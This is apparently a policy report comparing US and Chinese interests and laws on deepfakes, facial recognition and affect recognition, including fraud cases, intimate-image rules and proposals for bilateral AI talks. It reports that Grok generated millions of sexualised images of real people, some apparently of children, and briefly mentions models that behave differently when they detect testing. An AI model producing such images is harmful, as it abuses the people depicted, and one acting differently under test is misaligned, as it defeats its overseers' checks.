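# Shared US-China interests in reducing the risks of deepfakes, facial recognition and affect recognition

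## What are these technologies, and what is a shared interest between rivals?

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence (AI) and compete over it. Both also face problems at home from how people use the technology. Criminals clone faces and voices to steal money. People make sexual images of others without their consent. Companies hold face data that thieves can steal, and vendors sell software that supposedly reads emotions. Researchers in both countries argue that the two rivals could work together on AI risks, though they disagree about which should come first.

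Synthetic media are images, sound, video or text that AI has made or altered. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. Facial recognition compares faces to confirm or discover who someone is. Affect recognition, also called emotion recognition, infers an emotion or mental state from the face, voice, body or text.

### Cloning a face or a voice

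*Why Fake?* (2026), a paper on deepfake detectors, divides face deepfakes by what they change. A face swap replaces one person's face with another's but keeps the original pose and expression. Face reenactment keeps the person's identity but makes the face follow someone else's movements. Lip-syncing generates mouth movements to match an audio track.

Face-swapping software reduces a photo of the victim to a compact set of numbers that represents their identity. It then uses those numbers to redraw the impostor's face, keeping the impostor's pose, expression and background. According to *ID-Eraser* (2026), older systems needed separate training for every new face, which made them hard to use at scale.

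One public photo and a consumer graphics card are now enough to swap a face live during a video call, according to *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026). The attacker routes the result through a virtual camera, a program that the call software treats as an ordinary webcam. One widely reported video call with a fake chief financial officer led to a transfer of 25 million US dollars. In 108 live sessions, the researchers tested whether asking callers to turn their head or cover part of their face would expose a swap, since the software must draw those views in real time and may make mistakes. Some of the gestures helped little or not at all.

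Voice cloning takes three steps, according to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026). A speaker encoder turns a recording of the target into a numerical voice profile. An acoustic model uses the profile and the text to be spoken to predict the sound, often as a chart of how strong each frequency is at each moment. A vocoder turns this output into audible speech. Some systems need only a few seconds of recording.

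Listeners are poor at detecting fake speech. In a 2023 experiment that Sun and colleagues cite, people spotted it about 73% of the time, and they did no better in English than in Mandarin. In a 2025 study of clones from a commercial system, people correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60% of the time. As far as this evidence goes, American and Chinese bank customers are about equally easy to fool.

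### Turning a face into numbers

Facial recognition begins in much the same way as a face swap. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) divides the process into detection, feature extraction and comparison. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (da Hora, 2026) describes one common design. A camera scene holds about 2 million pixel values. The software finds a face, marks five points on it, and straightens and crops it to 12,544 pixels. A neural network then turns the crop into 512 numbers, which engineers call a template.

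Comparison is simple arithmetic. For two templates *a* and *b*, the system in da Hora's example computes

s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom line removes the effect of their vector lengths. The closer *s* is to 1, the more alike the faces are by the network's measure. The system reports a match when *s* is at least *t*, a threshold the operator chooses. Raising the threshold reduces false matches between different people but makes the system miss more true matches.

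Each developer scores matches on its own scale, and at least one scale runs from 0 to 19,000, according to the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024). A score of 0.9 therefore does not mean a 90% chance that the faces match. Templates are less anonymous than they look, because an attacker can, with some difficulty, use them to reconstruct something resembling the original face.

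The comparison can be used for verification, which checks one claimed identity, as when a phone unlocks for its owner, or for identification, which searches a database for an unknown face. A test report by Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025) describes two settings for such a search: how many candidates to return, and how similar a candidate must be to make the list. The National Academies found that operators in criminal investigations usually set no similarity threshold. The search then returns a ranked list even if the person is not in the database, and an officer has to judge whether any candidate is the right person. "A match" at a border gate therefore means something different from "a match" on a detective's screen, and a rule written for one may fit the other badly.

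### Assigning an emotion

Designers of affect recognition systems have to decide beforehand how to define emotion. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review the options in *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models*. Many systems use the psychologist Paul Ekman's six categories: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Others score valence (how pleasant the state is) and arousal (how activated the person is). Excitement and relaxation, for example, are both pleasant, but excitement has higher arousal. Some also score how much in control the person feels.

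Affect recognition can use a face, a voice, a text, a posture or a bodily measurement such as a heart trace. In a conventional system, a neural network learns from labelled examples to map this signal to a category or score. A general AI model can now do the same on request. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) reproduces the instructions for one such test, in which the model receives a definition of arousal and rates a parliamentary speech on a scale that starts at very subdued. People can do this without buying a product sold as emotion recognition, which would complicate any attempt to regulate emotion recognition as a product.

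Affect recognition differs from facial recognition in a deeper way. Two photos either show the same person or they do not, and someone can usually check. But a system may label a smile correctly and still be wrong about what the person feels. Wu and colleagues separate these two tasks, recognising a visible expression and estimating what a person actually experiences.

Legislators differ on whether facial recognition includes affect recognition. The Congressional Research Service points to one bill in the US House of Representatives that would count software that infers emotion as facial recognition, and another that would limit the term to software that establishes identity.

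### Three kinds of shared interest

Two governments share an interest when both would benefit if the same harm became less common. Rivals can share an interest for different reasons, and the reason affects how much they need each other.

Sometimes both countries suffer the same harm at home. The FBI counted 22,364 complaints about AI-related scams in 2025, with losses of 893 million dollars, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Cloned voices account for only some of these scams. *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026) lists the damage deepfakes do to social trust among the problems both countries face, though this is a scholar's judgement rather than a count of victims. Each government can act on a domestic harm without waiting for the other, but sharing what they learn would help.

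The same outsiders sometimes attack both the United States and China. In *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, Hass and Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington, describe both countries as potential targets of criminal networks and terrorists. A criminal group blocked by the safeguards on one country's models can turn to a less restrictive model from the other, which Hass and Chan call "safety arbitrage". Acting alone is not enough, because a gap in one country's safeguards also puts the other at risk.

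A mistake by either country can also hurt the other. Chan's *AI risks from non-state actors* gives the example of an attack that a third party disguises to look as if it came from the other country. A forged video would fit this pattern. Suppose a small group posts a convincing clip of an American admiral ordering a blockade, and officers in Beijing have an hour to decide whether it is real. Neither government wants them to get it wrong, and the quickest remedy is to call Washington. The channel for AI incidents that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up could be used for such calls.

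The categories fail when one of the governments is the attacker. Qi Haotian, who responded to Chan from the Chinese side, thinks deepfakes do limited harm on their own but become destabilising when used in coordinated influence operations, which are organised and usually concealed efforts to shape opinion. States can run such operations, as can criminals or militants.

### Interests, values and willingness

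Governments can share an interest without sharing values. Two governments can both want fewer fake videos even if one cares mostly about fraud victims and the other about public order, and they may disagree when a video is satire. Qi accepts this and recommends limiting cooperation to specific high-risk uses, so that the governments don't need to agree on political values.

A shared interest also doesn't guarantee a willingness to cooperate. The two governments held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Zheng Lefeng, another Chinese participant in the exchange with Chan, writes that it produced no substantive outcome and attributes this to differing threat perceptions, different policies and political change in the United States. Yet Zheng also describes the two countries' threat perceptions as "highly overlapping". Both could be true if the two sides fear many of the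 same things but rank them differently, or if experts see an overlap that officials do not.

Hass and Chan hold that practical steps do not require broad trust. This seems right for parallel safety rules, which each country can adopt by itself. It is less obvious for another of their proposals, sharing examples of attempted misuse and categories of attackers. That requires some narrow trust, because a country sharing such material has to believe that the other will not use it to learn where defences are weak.

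### The bodies involved

The US and Chinese institutions do not match well. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which would discuss deepfake fraud with Americans, is China's main regulator of online services and AI content, and it also polices political speech. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) traces the CAC to the Communist Party's propaganda system and describes it as a merged party and state institution, listed under the party's Central Committee. The CAC writes rules, issues fines and represents China in international meetings on cyber matters. Lingua Sinica's *Cyberspace Administration of China* calls it both regulator and censor, and notes that it carries out the work of a commission chaired by Xi Jinping.

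No American agency combines those jobs. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers and promotes competition. In May 2026 it also began enforcing a law on removing intimate images shared without consent. The FTC (2026) presents the law partly as a response to AI.

TC260 is China's national committee on cybersecurity standards. It works under the CAC, the national standards administration and the industry ministry, according to SESEC (2024), the office of a European standards expert in China. An agenda from SESEC (2026) lists its chairman as a deputy director of the CAC. SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* reports that by April 2026 the committee had published more than 400 national standards, and that its new working group on AI security had 89 members, including the Chinese arms of Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. American firms therefore already belong to a group that helps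 shape Chinese AI standards, though membership is little evidence of influence.

TC260's nearest American equivalent is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which measures how well facial recognition works. By law, NIST also encourages federal agencies to use voluntary standards in place of government ones. TC260, by contrast, drafts some standards that will bind companies.

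The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, publishes an open standard for recording provenance, which is where a piece of media came from and how it changed. C2PA counted more than 6,000 members and affiliates by February 2026, and C2PA (2026) announced in July that TikTok had joined its steering committee.

In Track II dialogues, experts from two countries talk without negotiating for their governments. Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run one on AI and national security since October 2019, and Chan, Qi and Zheng take part.

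### Restricting a tool and keeping it

A government can consider a tool dangerous in private hands and still want to use it. Facial recognition that lets a stalker search for any face threatens people whom the state should protect, and it can also help police find a suspect. Officials can consistently want to stop the stalker and equip the police, but they are unlikely to offer a rival a general ban on the technology.

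Chinese practice shows part of this. In 2022 the CAC fined the ride-hailing company DiDi 1.2 billion dollars for violating data and privacy laws, although DigiChina suspects that politics mattered more than data security. SESEC reports that a TC260 draft on internet-connected cameras covers those that households buy but not those used for public security. The draft is only weak evidence, because a consumer standard has an obvious reason to cover only consumer products, but it does leave the state's cameras outside its requirements.

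In the United States, government is less of a single actor. The Congressional Research Service lists federal uses of facial recognition that include airport checks, building security and Army research on recognising faces in the dark. It also describes restrictions on government itself, such as state and local laws that limit police use and a House bill that would stop the federal government from using facial recognition to verify identity.

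An agreement between two governments to curb companies and criminals may not address the larger worry for the person in front of the camera. Da Hora goes further and rejects the whole method, arguing that better accuracy cannot repair the wrong once an institution treats 512 numbers as the authoritative version of a person. Da Hora therefore calls for abolition, a position neither government is close to taking.

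### Arguing from shared risk

Experts on both sides nonetheless start from the risks the two countries share. Sun, writing from Tsinghua, wants the countries to see themselves as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors. The risks Sun lists include loss of control over advanced systems, AI-assisted biological threats, terrorism and deepfakes. Sun expects low trust and the difficulty of verification to limit cooperation to less sensitive areas for now, while Track II talks build expert agreement that officials might later use.

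Chan also lists deepfakes among seven dangers from criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups. But the limits on AI models that the essay proposes for the two governments cover cyber, chemical and biological uses. The interview by Hass and Chan before the presidents' meeting in May 2026 does not mention deepfakes.

The priorities don't divide neatly by country, since Qi's and Zheng's proposals also lean towards cyber and biological misuse. This suggests that many security specialists in both countries rank deepfakes below mass-casualty threats. People who join such dialogues presumably already favour talking, so their agreement is weak evidence of what their governments will accept. None of them lists facial or affect recognition among the risks to tackle together.

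## How far do American and Chinese policy documents agree on AI risks?

Written policy is a better guide than expert opinion to what the two countries might accept. In an early comparison, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) gathered public statements from officials and scientists about extreme dangers, such as AI systems that escape human control. They did not aim to be systematic, and they left bias and fairness to later researchers.

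Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. They read 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, in the original languages. This helps with words such as the Chinese *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security. They sorted 430 passages by subject, using categories adapted from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, and graded the overlap between the two countries on each subject as strong, moderate or weak. The grades measure how similar the documents are, not how much either country does about the risks.

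The overlap was strong on transparency to users (people should know when and how AI affects them) and reliability (systems should work as intended). It was moderate on bias and on watermarking, which puts a detectable mark in synthetic media, and weak on privacy. The Chinese documents contained little about persuasion as a dangerous capability, meaning a model's power to change what people believe or do.

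Despite that gap, Chinese officials do care what AI tells people. Wasil and Durgin quote TC260's 2024 security requirements for generative AI, which list incitement to subvert state power among the main risks of AI-generated content. They also require providers to suspend a user who enters illegal or "unhealthy" information three times in a row or five times in a day. These rules cover forbidden content whether or not it persuades anyone, while a concern about persuasion would extend to models that change minds with legal messages. The two governments could therefore condemn the same AI-run influence campaign for different reasons.

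### How much weight the grades can bear

None of the study's eight risk categories covers deepfakes, facial recognition or affect recognition, so any agreement on these has to be inferred. Facial recognition raises concerns about privacy, where the overlap was weak, and bias, where it was moderate, which suggests limited agreement. Agreement seems more likely on deepfakes, since watermarking and transparency are both relevant to them. It is hardest to infer for affect recognition, because both countries could want AI to be reliable whether or not they believe that software can read emotions.

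The grades also depend on who did the reading. Researchers who sort text often have two people code the same passages separately, then calculate a measure such as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the share of passages on which the two coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80% and chance alone would produce 50%, kappa is 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement. Siddiqui and colleagues reported no formal measure of this kind. A second team of readers would probably find the same difference between strong and weak overlap, but might draw the line between strong and moderate differently.

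The team reviewed more than twice as many Chinese documents as American ones, so it had more chances to find any given concern on the Chinese side. The absence of persuasion from the Chinese documents is therefore more informative than the absence of a concern from the American ones.

A bigger problem is that the documents reflect policy as of April 2024, and President Trump has since rescinded the main American source, President Biden's executive order on AI.

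### What has changed since 2024

The last column of this table is a judgement based on national policy in both countries since 2025.

| Subject | Overlap in the study | What remains in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Strong | Still strong, with more emphasis on security |
| Transparency to users | Strong | Weaker, because US federal policy offers less |
| Bias | Moderate | Mostly gone at the federal level |
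| Watermarking | Moderate | A shared problem with different remedies |
| Privacy | Weak | Still weak |

American and Chinese policy documents have continued to agree most about the need for reliable AI. The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* acknowledges that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It calls for research on making models easier to interpret and harder to fool, and for better ways to test them. Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI must be "secure and controllable", and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, according to Xiao (2026) in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. China's 2025 emergency plan also places AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to Elmgren and Koh in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*.

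However, similar words may hide different aims. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, warns in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that "controllable" can mean protecting users or protecting a country's own technology from foreign threats. Kimmel saw similar confusion in earlier talks on cybersecurity. The American plan ties reliability mainly to defence and national security. Neither government has been stressing reliability failures such as a false face match at a police station.

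Federal policy on bias has changed direction. The Action Plan directs NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its framework for managing AI risks. A companion order covers the AI models that federal agencies buy. According to the law firm Fenwick's *Trump Administration Releases Sweeping AI Action Plan*, the order directs developers not to build "partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The Justice Department has also joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

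In Washington, "bias" now mostly means political slant, whereas in debates about facial recognition it usually refers to problems such as a system making more mistakes with some groups of people than with others. A Chinese official who wanted to discuss unequal error rates would find more interest in some American states than in the federal government.

The exception for judgments that users can readily see is a limited form of transparency. China went much further in September 2025, when it made labels on synthetic media compulsory. These labels serve both transparency and watermarking.

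The Biden order asked for federal guidance on watermarks. The Action Plan does not mention watermarks, but it calls malicious deepfakes a risk that many Americans recognise and treats deepfakes largely as a problem of fake evidence in court. The administration asks NIST to consider turning its deepfake evaluation programme into a formal guideline with a voluntary benchmark, and asks the Justice Department to advise agencies on a standard for suspect evidence. American federal policy therefore concentrates on examining doubtful files afterwards, while China's relies on marking files when they are made. The two methods could work together, since a mark would help an examiner. But Siddiqui and colleagues' suggestion that C2PA work with Chinese firms now depends more on companies than on the US government.

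Privacy was the weakest of these overlaps in 2024, and the Action Plan does little to strengthen it. The plan mentions privacy mainly as something to respect while the country builds large scientific datasets. It mentions facial recognition only where the administration accuses Chinese companies of trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance, which is one of its reasons for countering Chinese influence in standards bodies. The plan does not mention affect recognition.

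American officials have become more active on other AI risks. An executive order of June 2026 gives three agencies 60 days to create classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. The center focuses on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Tests in these areas don't measure how well a model can imitate someone's voice.

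### What experts wanted on the agenda in 2026

The US and Chinese presidents agreed in May 2026 to start an official AI dialogue, but the Chinese announcement did not specify any topics. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Experts in both countries have since suggested what else the talks should cover.

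Most of the American proposals are narrow. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, wants the two sides to discuss how to test models for extreme risks. Singer blames the failure of the 2024 talks partly on the Americans sending technical experts while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted relief from export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, suggest three topics: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could catastrophically damage critical infrastructure. Elmgren and Koh propose a channel for urgent incidents such as malfunctions, loss of control and the theft of models. None of the three proposals includes deepfakes, facial recognition or affect recognition.

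Other Americans have focused on the pace of development or on how to organise the talks. The Center for American Progress (2026), a left-leaning think tank, wanted the governments to share their concerns about loss of control and begin discussing how to slow development. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, would start with shared definitions and regular exchanges of information. At a Brookings event in October, Kyle Chan suggested starting by sharing limited information about worrying incidents, and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wanted exchanges on how to test models that behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) mentions no discussion of deepfakes at the event, although Chan has listed them among the dangers from non-state groups.

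Chinese experts name deepfakes more often. Sun Chenghao does, and so does Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai, who proposes exchanges on deepfake detection and content provenance and counts AI-enabled fraud among the high-risk issues for talks. Xiao Qian's list in May covered safety testing, joint exercises, terminology and communication about incidents. By September Xiao had added deepfakes, fraud, and provenance and watermarking systems that work across borders.

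Dong Ting makes the fullest case for cooperation on disinformation, in a collection of essays by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* After years of observing the two countries' AI dialogues, Dong finds that disinformation has "barely entered the conversation" except as an accusation. People can make a convincing video in minutes, but experts may need days or weeks to examine it, and by then a government may already have protested or retaliated. Dong proposes that the two governments use their crisis channels to gain a few hours for checking before they respond in public. They would also make their provenance standards compatible, so that a label applied in one country still works in the other, and each would publish more authoritative records that people and AI systems can consult.

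Other contributors to the Chinese debate have different priorities. In the same collection, Qi Haotian writes about military AI and mentions deepfakes as one of several things that could mislead leaders in a crisis. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that the US-China AI dialogue next discuss developers' duties before they release a system.

Three of the four Chinese experts who name deepfakes, Xiao, Sun and Dong, work at the same Tsinghua research centre, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a trend than it would be if they worked separately. Sun's list is also very long, covering jobs, climate and the ethics of human identity, so including deepfakes is a weak sign of priority. These proposals can't be treated as official policy either. Xiao wrote in September that Beijing had yet to set out a clear public agenda for the talks.

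Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six people from Track II or AI safety work to rate twelve topics for US-China talks, some taken from Siddiqui and colleagues, from 1 to 5 for value and for feasibility. AI-enabled weapons threats, biosecurity controls on models, risks from non-state actors, and nuclear risk had the highest combined scores. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. Kimmel recruited the participants largely through personal contacts, so the results don't represent the views of either country. In this poll, people who had negotiated with China expected less from talks than those who meet Chinese experts informally.

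Deepfakes could still reach the official agenda as a risk from non-state actors. Xiao classes them that way, alongside fraud by transnational criminal groups. But Bessent used the term "non-state actors" when talking about access to powerful models. Keeping the most advanced models from criminals would do little to prevent face-swapping fraud, which requires only a consumer graphics card. Facial and affect recognition fit the category even less well, because many of their main users are governments and established companies.

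## Which uses of deepfakes do both governments try to stop?

Both governments already act against deepfakes at home, though deepfakes may be missing from most proposals for official talks. Both are concerned about four harms: fraud by impersonation, sexual images made without consent, the use of someone's face or voice for profit, and false reports that cause panic.

### Fraud by impersonation

The FBI's total of $893 million lost to AI-related scams in 2025 comes from complaints, so it leaves out victims who never complained. It may also leave out those who never realised that a scammer had used AI, such as a grandmother who still believes a cloned voice was her grandson's.

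Chinese police have publicised individual cases of deepfake fraud. In April 2023 the legal representative of a technology company in Fuzhou took a video call from someone who looked and sounded like a friend, and within ten minutes he had sent 4.3 million yuan, about 600,000 dollars. Police in Baotou announced the case and said they had worked with a bank to stop about 3.4 million yuan of the transfer. The engineering firm Arup transferred 25 million dollars in Hong Kong after a call with a fake chief financial officer. Hong Kong has its own legal system, and the mainland's deepfake rules do not apply there.

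These cases show that the method can fool experienced businesspeople, but not how often criminals use it. The American total gives a sense of scale, but it doesn't count this method separately.

### Sexual images made without consent

Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress real people, including children, in photographs. Police arrested several users for producing child sexual abuse material, and other people sued xAI, according to Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn on the blog Techdirt. In July xAI sued a user.

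The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It examined a random sample of 20,000 images out of about 4.6 million and scaled up the result, so the estimate for children depends on only about 100 images. The larger estimate is more reliable, but it is not a count of victims, because a picture alone does not show whether the person in it consented.

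The Chinese figures measure enforcement, so they rise when officials work harder, whether or not the abuse has grown. In 2025 the CAC ran a campaign against AI misuse. Its targets included tools that undress people in photos with one click and tools that clone faces and voices without permission. In June the CAC reported that it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed about 960,000 pieces of content. Those totals combine sexual images with every other kind of content the campaign covered.

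### Using a face or voice for profit

Courts in both countries have heard similar complaints about cloned voices. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ruled in China's first case on an AI-generated voice, according to Beijing Review's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026). A voice actor had found that companies were selling a text-to-speech product made from her recordings. The court held that using AI to recreate an identifiable voice without consent can infringe a person's rights, and it awarded her 250,000 yuan (about $35,000).

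The voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sued Lovo in New York, accusing the company of selling clones of their voices. In July 2025 a federal judge let their claims under New York's civil rights and consumer laws proceed but dismissed their federal trademark claims. The actors depended largely on the law of one state, while the Chinese plaintiff could rely on a civil code that applies throughout mainland China.

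### False reports that cause panic

In May 2023 a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter. Share prices dipped briefly before the local fire department said there had been no explosion. After an earthquake in Tibet in January 2025, people shared an AI-generated picture of a child trapped under rubble as news, although someone had made it weeks earlier. Police in Qinghai province detained a person who had linked the picture to the earthquake.

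Both pictures misled the public, but officials announced a detention only over the Chinese one. The two countries' laws differ in the same way.

### What the Chinese rules require

China's main rules on deepfakes, the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022, translated in AGORA), have been in force since 10 January 2023. They cover "deep synthesis", the legal term for technologies that generate or alter text, sound, images, video or virtual scenes. To see how the rules apply step by step, suppose someone wants to use an app to put a colleague's face into a video.

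Before releasing an app to the public, its provider must assess the security of any tool that edits faces or voices. App stores must check that the provider has done so. The provider must then verify each user's real identity, for example with a mobile or identity card number, and may not let unverified users publish anything.

When the user chooses to edit a face, the provider must prompt them to inform the colleague and get the colleague's separate consent to this particular use. The provider must also review what the user uploads and what the software produces. It must add a technical mark to the video, keep a log, and add a noticeable label if the video could mislead people. Nobody may remove or hide the mark or the label. If the video spreads false information, the provider must correct it and report it to the authorities.

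Consent is the weakest of these steps. The provider only has to remind the user to ask for it, so an app can comply even if the user ignores the reminder. The rules refer to penalties in other laws and set no fines of their own.

In April 2026 the CAC published draft rules on "digital virtual humans", which would strengthen some of these duties. These are virtual figures that simulate human appearance and have traits such as a voice, behaviour or personality. They may copy a real person or be wholly invented. *Draft rules to regulate digital human services* (Li, 2026) reports that officials justified the draft by citing impersonation of public figures, fraud, misleading advertising and violations of personal rights.

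The draft would require anyone who builds a digital human from sensitive personal information, such as face data, to get the person's separate consent. Huang Chunlin, a lawyer who advises retailers on the draft, warns that an endorsement contract with a performer does not automatically include the right to make a digital double. Huang also sees a conflict between a company's wish for a lasting licence and a person's right to withdraw consent, and recommends that contracts specify when the company must remove the double.

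The draft would require the words "digital human" to remain visible for as long as the figure is on display, so a notice at the start of a video would not be enough. Providers, the businesses that use the figures and the platforms that distribute them would all share this duty.

Another provision would ban using a digital human to get past face, voice or other identity checks, according to Biometric Update's *China's draft rules on AI 'virtual humans' target biometric deepfakes*. This would cover trying to open a bank account with a swapped face. It would not obviously cover the Fuzhou call, where the criminal fooled a person rather than a security system, although the draft separately bans fraud.

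The fines in China's draft measures on digital virtual humans would be modest. CTILS's *Analysis of China's Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026) lists fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious violations or refusal to correct them, and up to 200,000 yuan (about $29,500) for violations that endanger life or health and cause harm. The power to suspend a service would matter far more to a large platform.

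The CAC does not appear to have adopted the draft. The consultation closed on 6 May 2026, and in July Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of technology regulation, still listed the CAC as processing the comments. Separate rules on AI companions took effect that month, but Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) says they address emotional dependency, with limits on excessive use and duties to intervene in a crisis.

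On 7 September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court issued guidelines on deepfakes without waiting for the CAC. They forbid creating or distributing a recognisable digital replica of another person without consent. An AI provider is liable if it learns that its system has produced infringing content and fails to act in time, and a user is liable for deliberately prompting a system to produce such content. Someone facing serious and irreversible harm, such as a victim of a sexual deepfake, can ask for an injunction before the case is over. Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office, argued that "we cannot expect every consumer to become an expert at spotting deception".

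### What the American rules require

The main US federal law on deepfakes, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, covers only intimate images. Since May 2025 it has been a crime to knowingly publish such images, real or synthetic, without consent (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan 2026, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*). The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. The Act also covers threats to publish, but it does not punish someone who makes an image and keeps it private. Chinese rules cover making forbidden content as well as publishing it.

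Since 19 May 2026, the second part of the Act has required platforms to offer victims a way to request removal of an image, and to remove it and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The duty applies to services that mainly host material from their users. Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan expect this to include many messaging and gaming services, though they find it unclear how broadly the FTC will interpret "service". A platform that fails to comply risks a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation.

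The FTC began with warnings. Shortly before the deadline, its chairman wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, X and TikTok, and the agency opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore requests. On 20 May it sent letters to 12 websites, some of which offered "nudify" tools that turn ordinary photos into nude images, according to Digital Policy Alert. The letters impose no penalty, so they are weak evidence of how the FTC will treat a platform that refuses a request.

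Federal law does less about impersonation. An FTC rule bans posing as a government agency or a business, and ordinary fraud law covers a scammer who poses as the victim's grandson. Newsroom America reported that in September 2026 the FTC asked for comments on whether to extend the rule or take other action against advertising practices that help impersonation scams spread. Either step would bring US policy closer to China's practice of imposing duties on intermediaries.

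State legislatures have filled some of the gaps. Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan report that almost every state has criminal rules on deepfakes. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects a person's voice as well as their name and image, and lets people sue over tools whose main purpose is to copy these without authorisation. Minnesota has gone further on sexual images by banning nudification technology itself.

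The NO FAKES Act, a bill in Congress, would create a federal intellectual property right in a person's voice and likeness, according to Eileen McDermott's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026). Platforms would have to remove unauthorised deepfakes and could owe up to 750,000 dollars per work, according to Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously in June. Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Americans whose voices are cloned for profit therefore still depend mostly on state law.

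### The rules side by side

The table combines the deepfake rules with the general criminal and civil laws that support them.

| Harm | Country | Main duty | Who must act | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | China | Verify users and prevent fraud; the draft would ban defeating identity checks | AI providers and users | Up to life in prison for the largest frauds |
| Fraud | US | Do not deceive people for money | Mainly the scammer | Usually up to 20 years for fraud by wire |
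| Sexual images | China | Do not make or spread them; act on notice | Users and AI providers | Damages or an injunction; prison for serious obscenity offences |
| Sexual images | US | Do not publish them; remove them within 48 hours of a request | Publishers and platforms | Up to 2 or 3 years in prison; up to $53,088 per violation for platforms |
| Likeness | China | Obtain separate consent | Users, after a prompt from the provider | Damages; the draft would add fines |
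| Likeness | US | Depends on the state | Usually whoever exploits the likeness | Depends on the state; NO FAKES would add up to $750,000 per work |
| False reports | China | Do not spread them; correct and report them | Users and AI providers | Up to 7 years in prison if the consequences are serious |
| False reports | US | No general duty; some hoaxes about attacks are crimes | The person behind the hoax | Usually up to 5 years for such a hoax |

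The two governments' rules are most alike on sexual deepfakes. Both forbid people to publish them without consent and expect companies to act once a victim complains, though the US sets a more precise deadline and China puts more responsibility on the makers of the tools. Both also try to stop fraud, but China requires app companies to verify their users' identities before any crime takes place, while the US mostly prosecutes the criminals afterwards.

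False reports are the poorest match, because the two legal systems disagree about whether lying to the public is an offence at all.

### Political content, real names and free speech

The Chinese rules protect the state as well as the person depicted. Deep synthesis services must keep to the "correct political direction", and nobody may use them for illegal activities that harm the image of the nation. The draft rules on digital humans would prohibit content that incites subversion of the state or the overthrow of the socialist system, as well as "historical nihilism", the party's term for accounts of history that contradict the official one.

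Labelling a deepfake as AI-made does not exempt it from China's rules on political content. A cartoonish deepfake of a national leader singing, prominently labelled as AI-made, would deceive and defraud no one, but it could still break those rules. In the United States, the Constitution would almost certainly protect it as satire.

The First Amendment protects many false statements, which limits what American legislators can ban. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and a majority of the justices rejected the idea that falsehood alone puts speech outside the First Amendment. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down, on free-speech grounds, a California law against deceptive election deepfakes. Congress had an easier task with intimate images because they plainly harm the victim even if nobody believes they are real.

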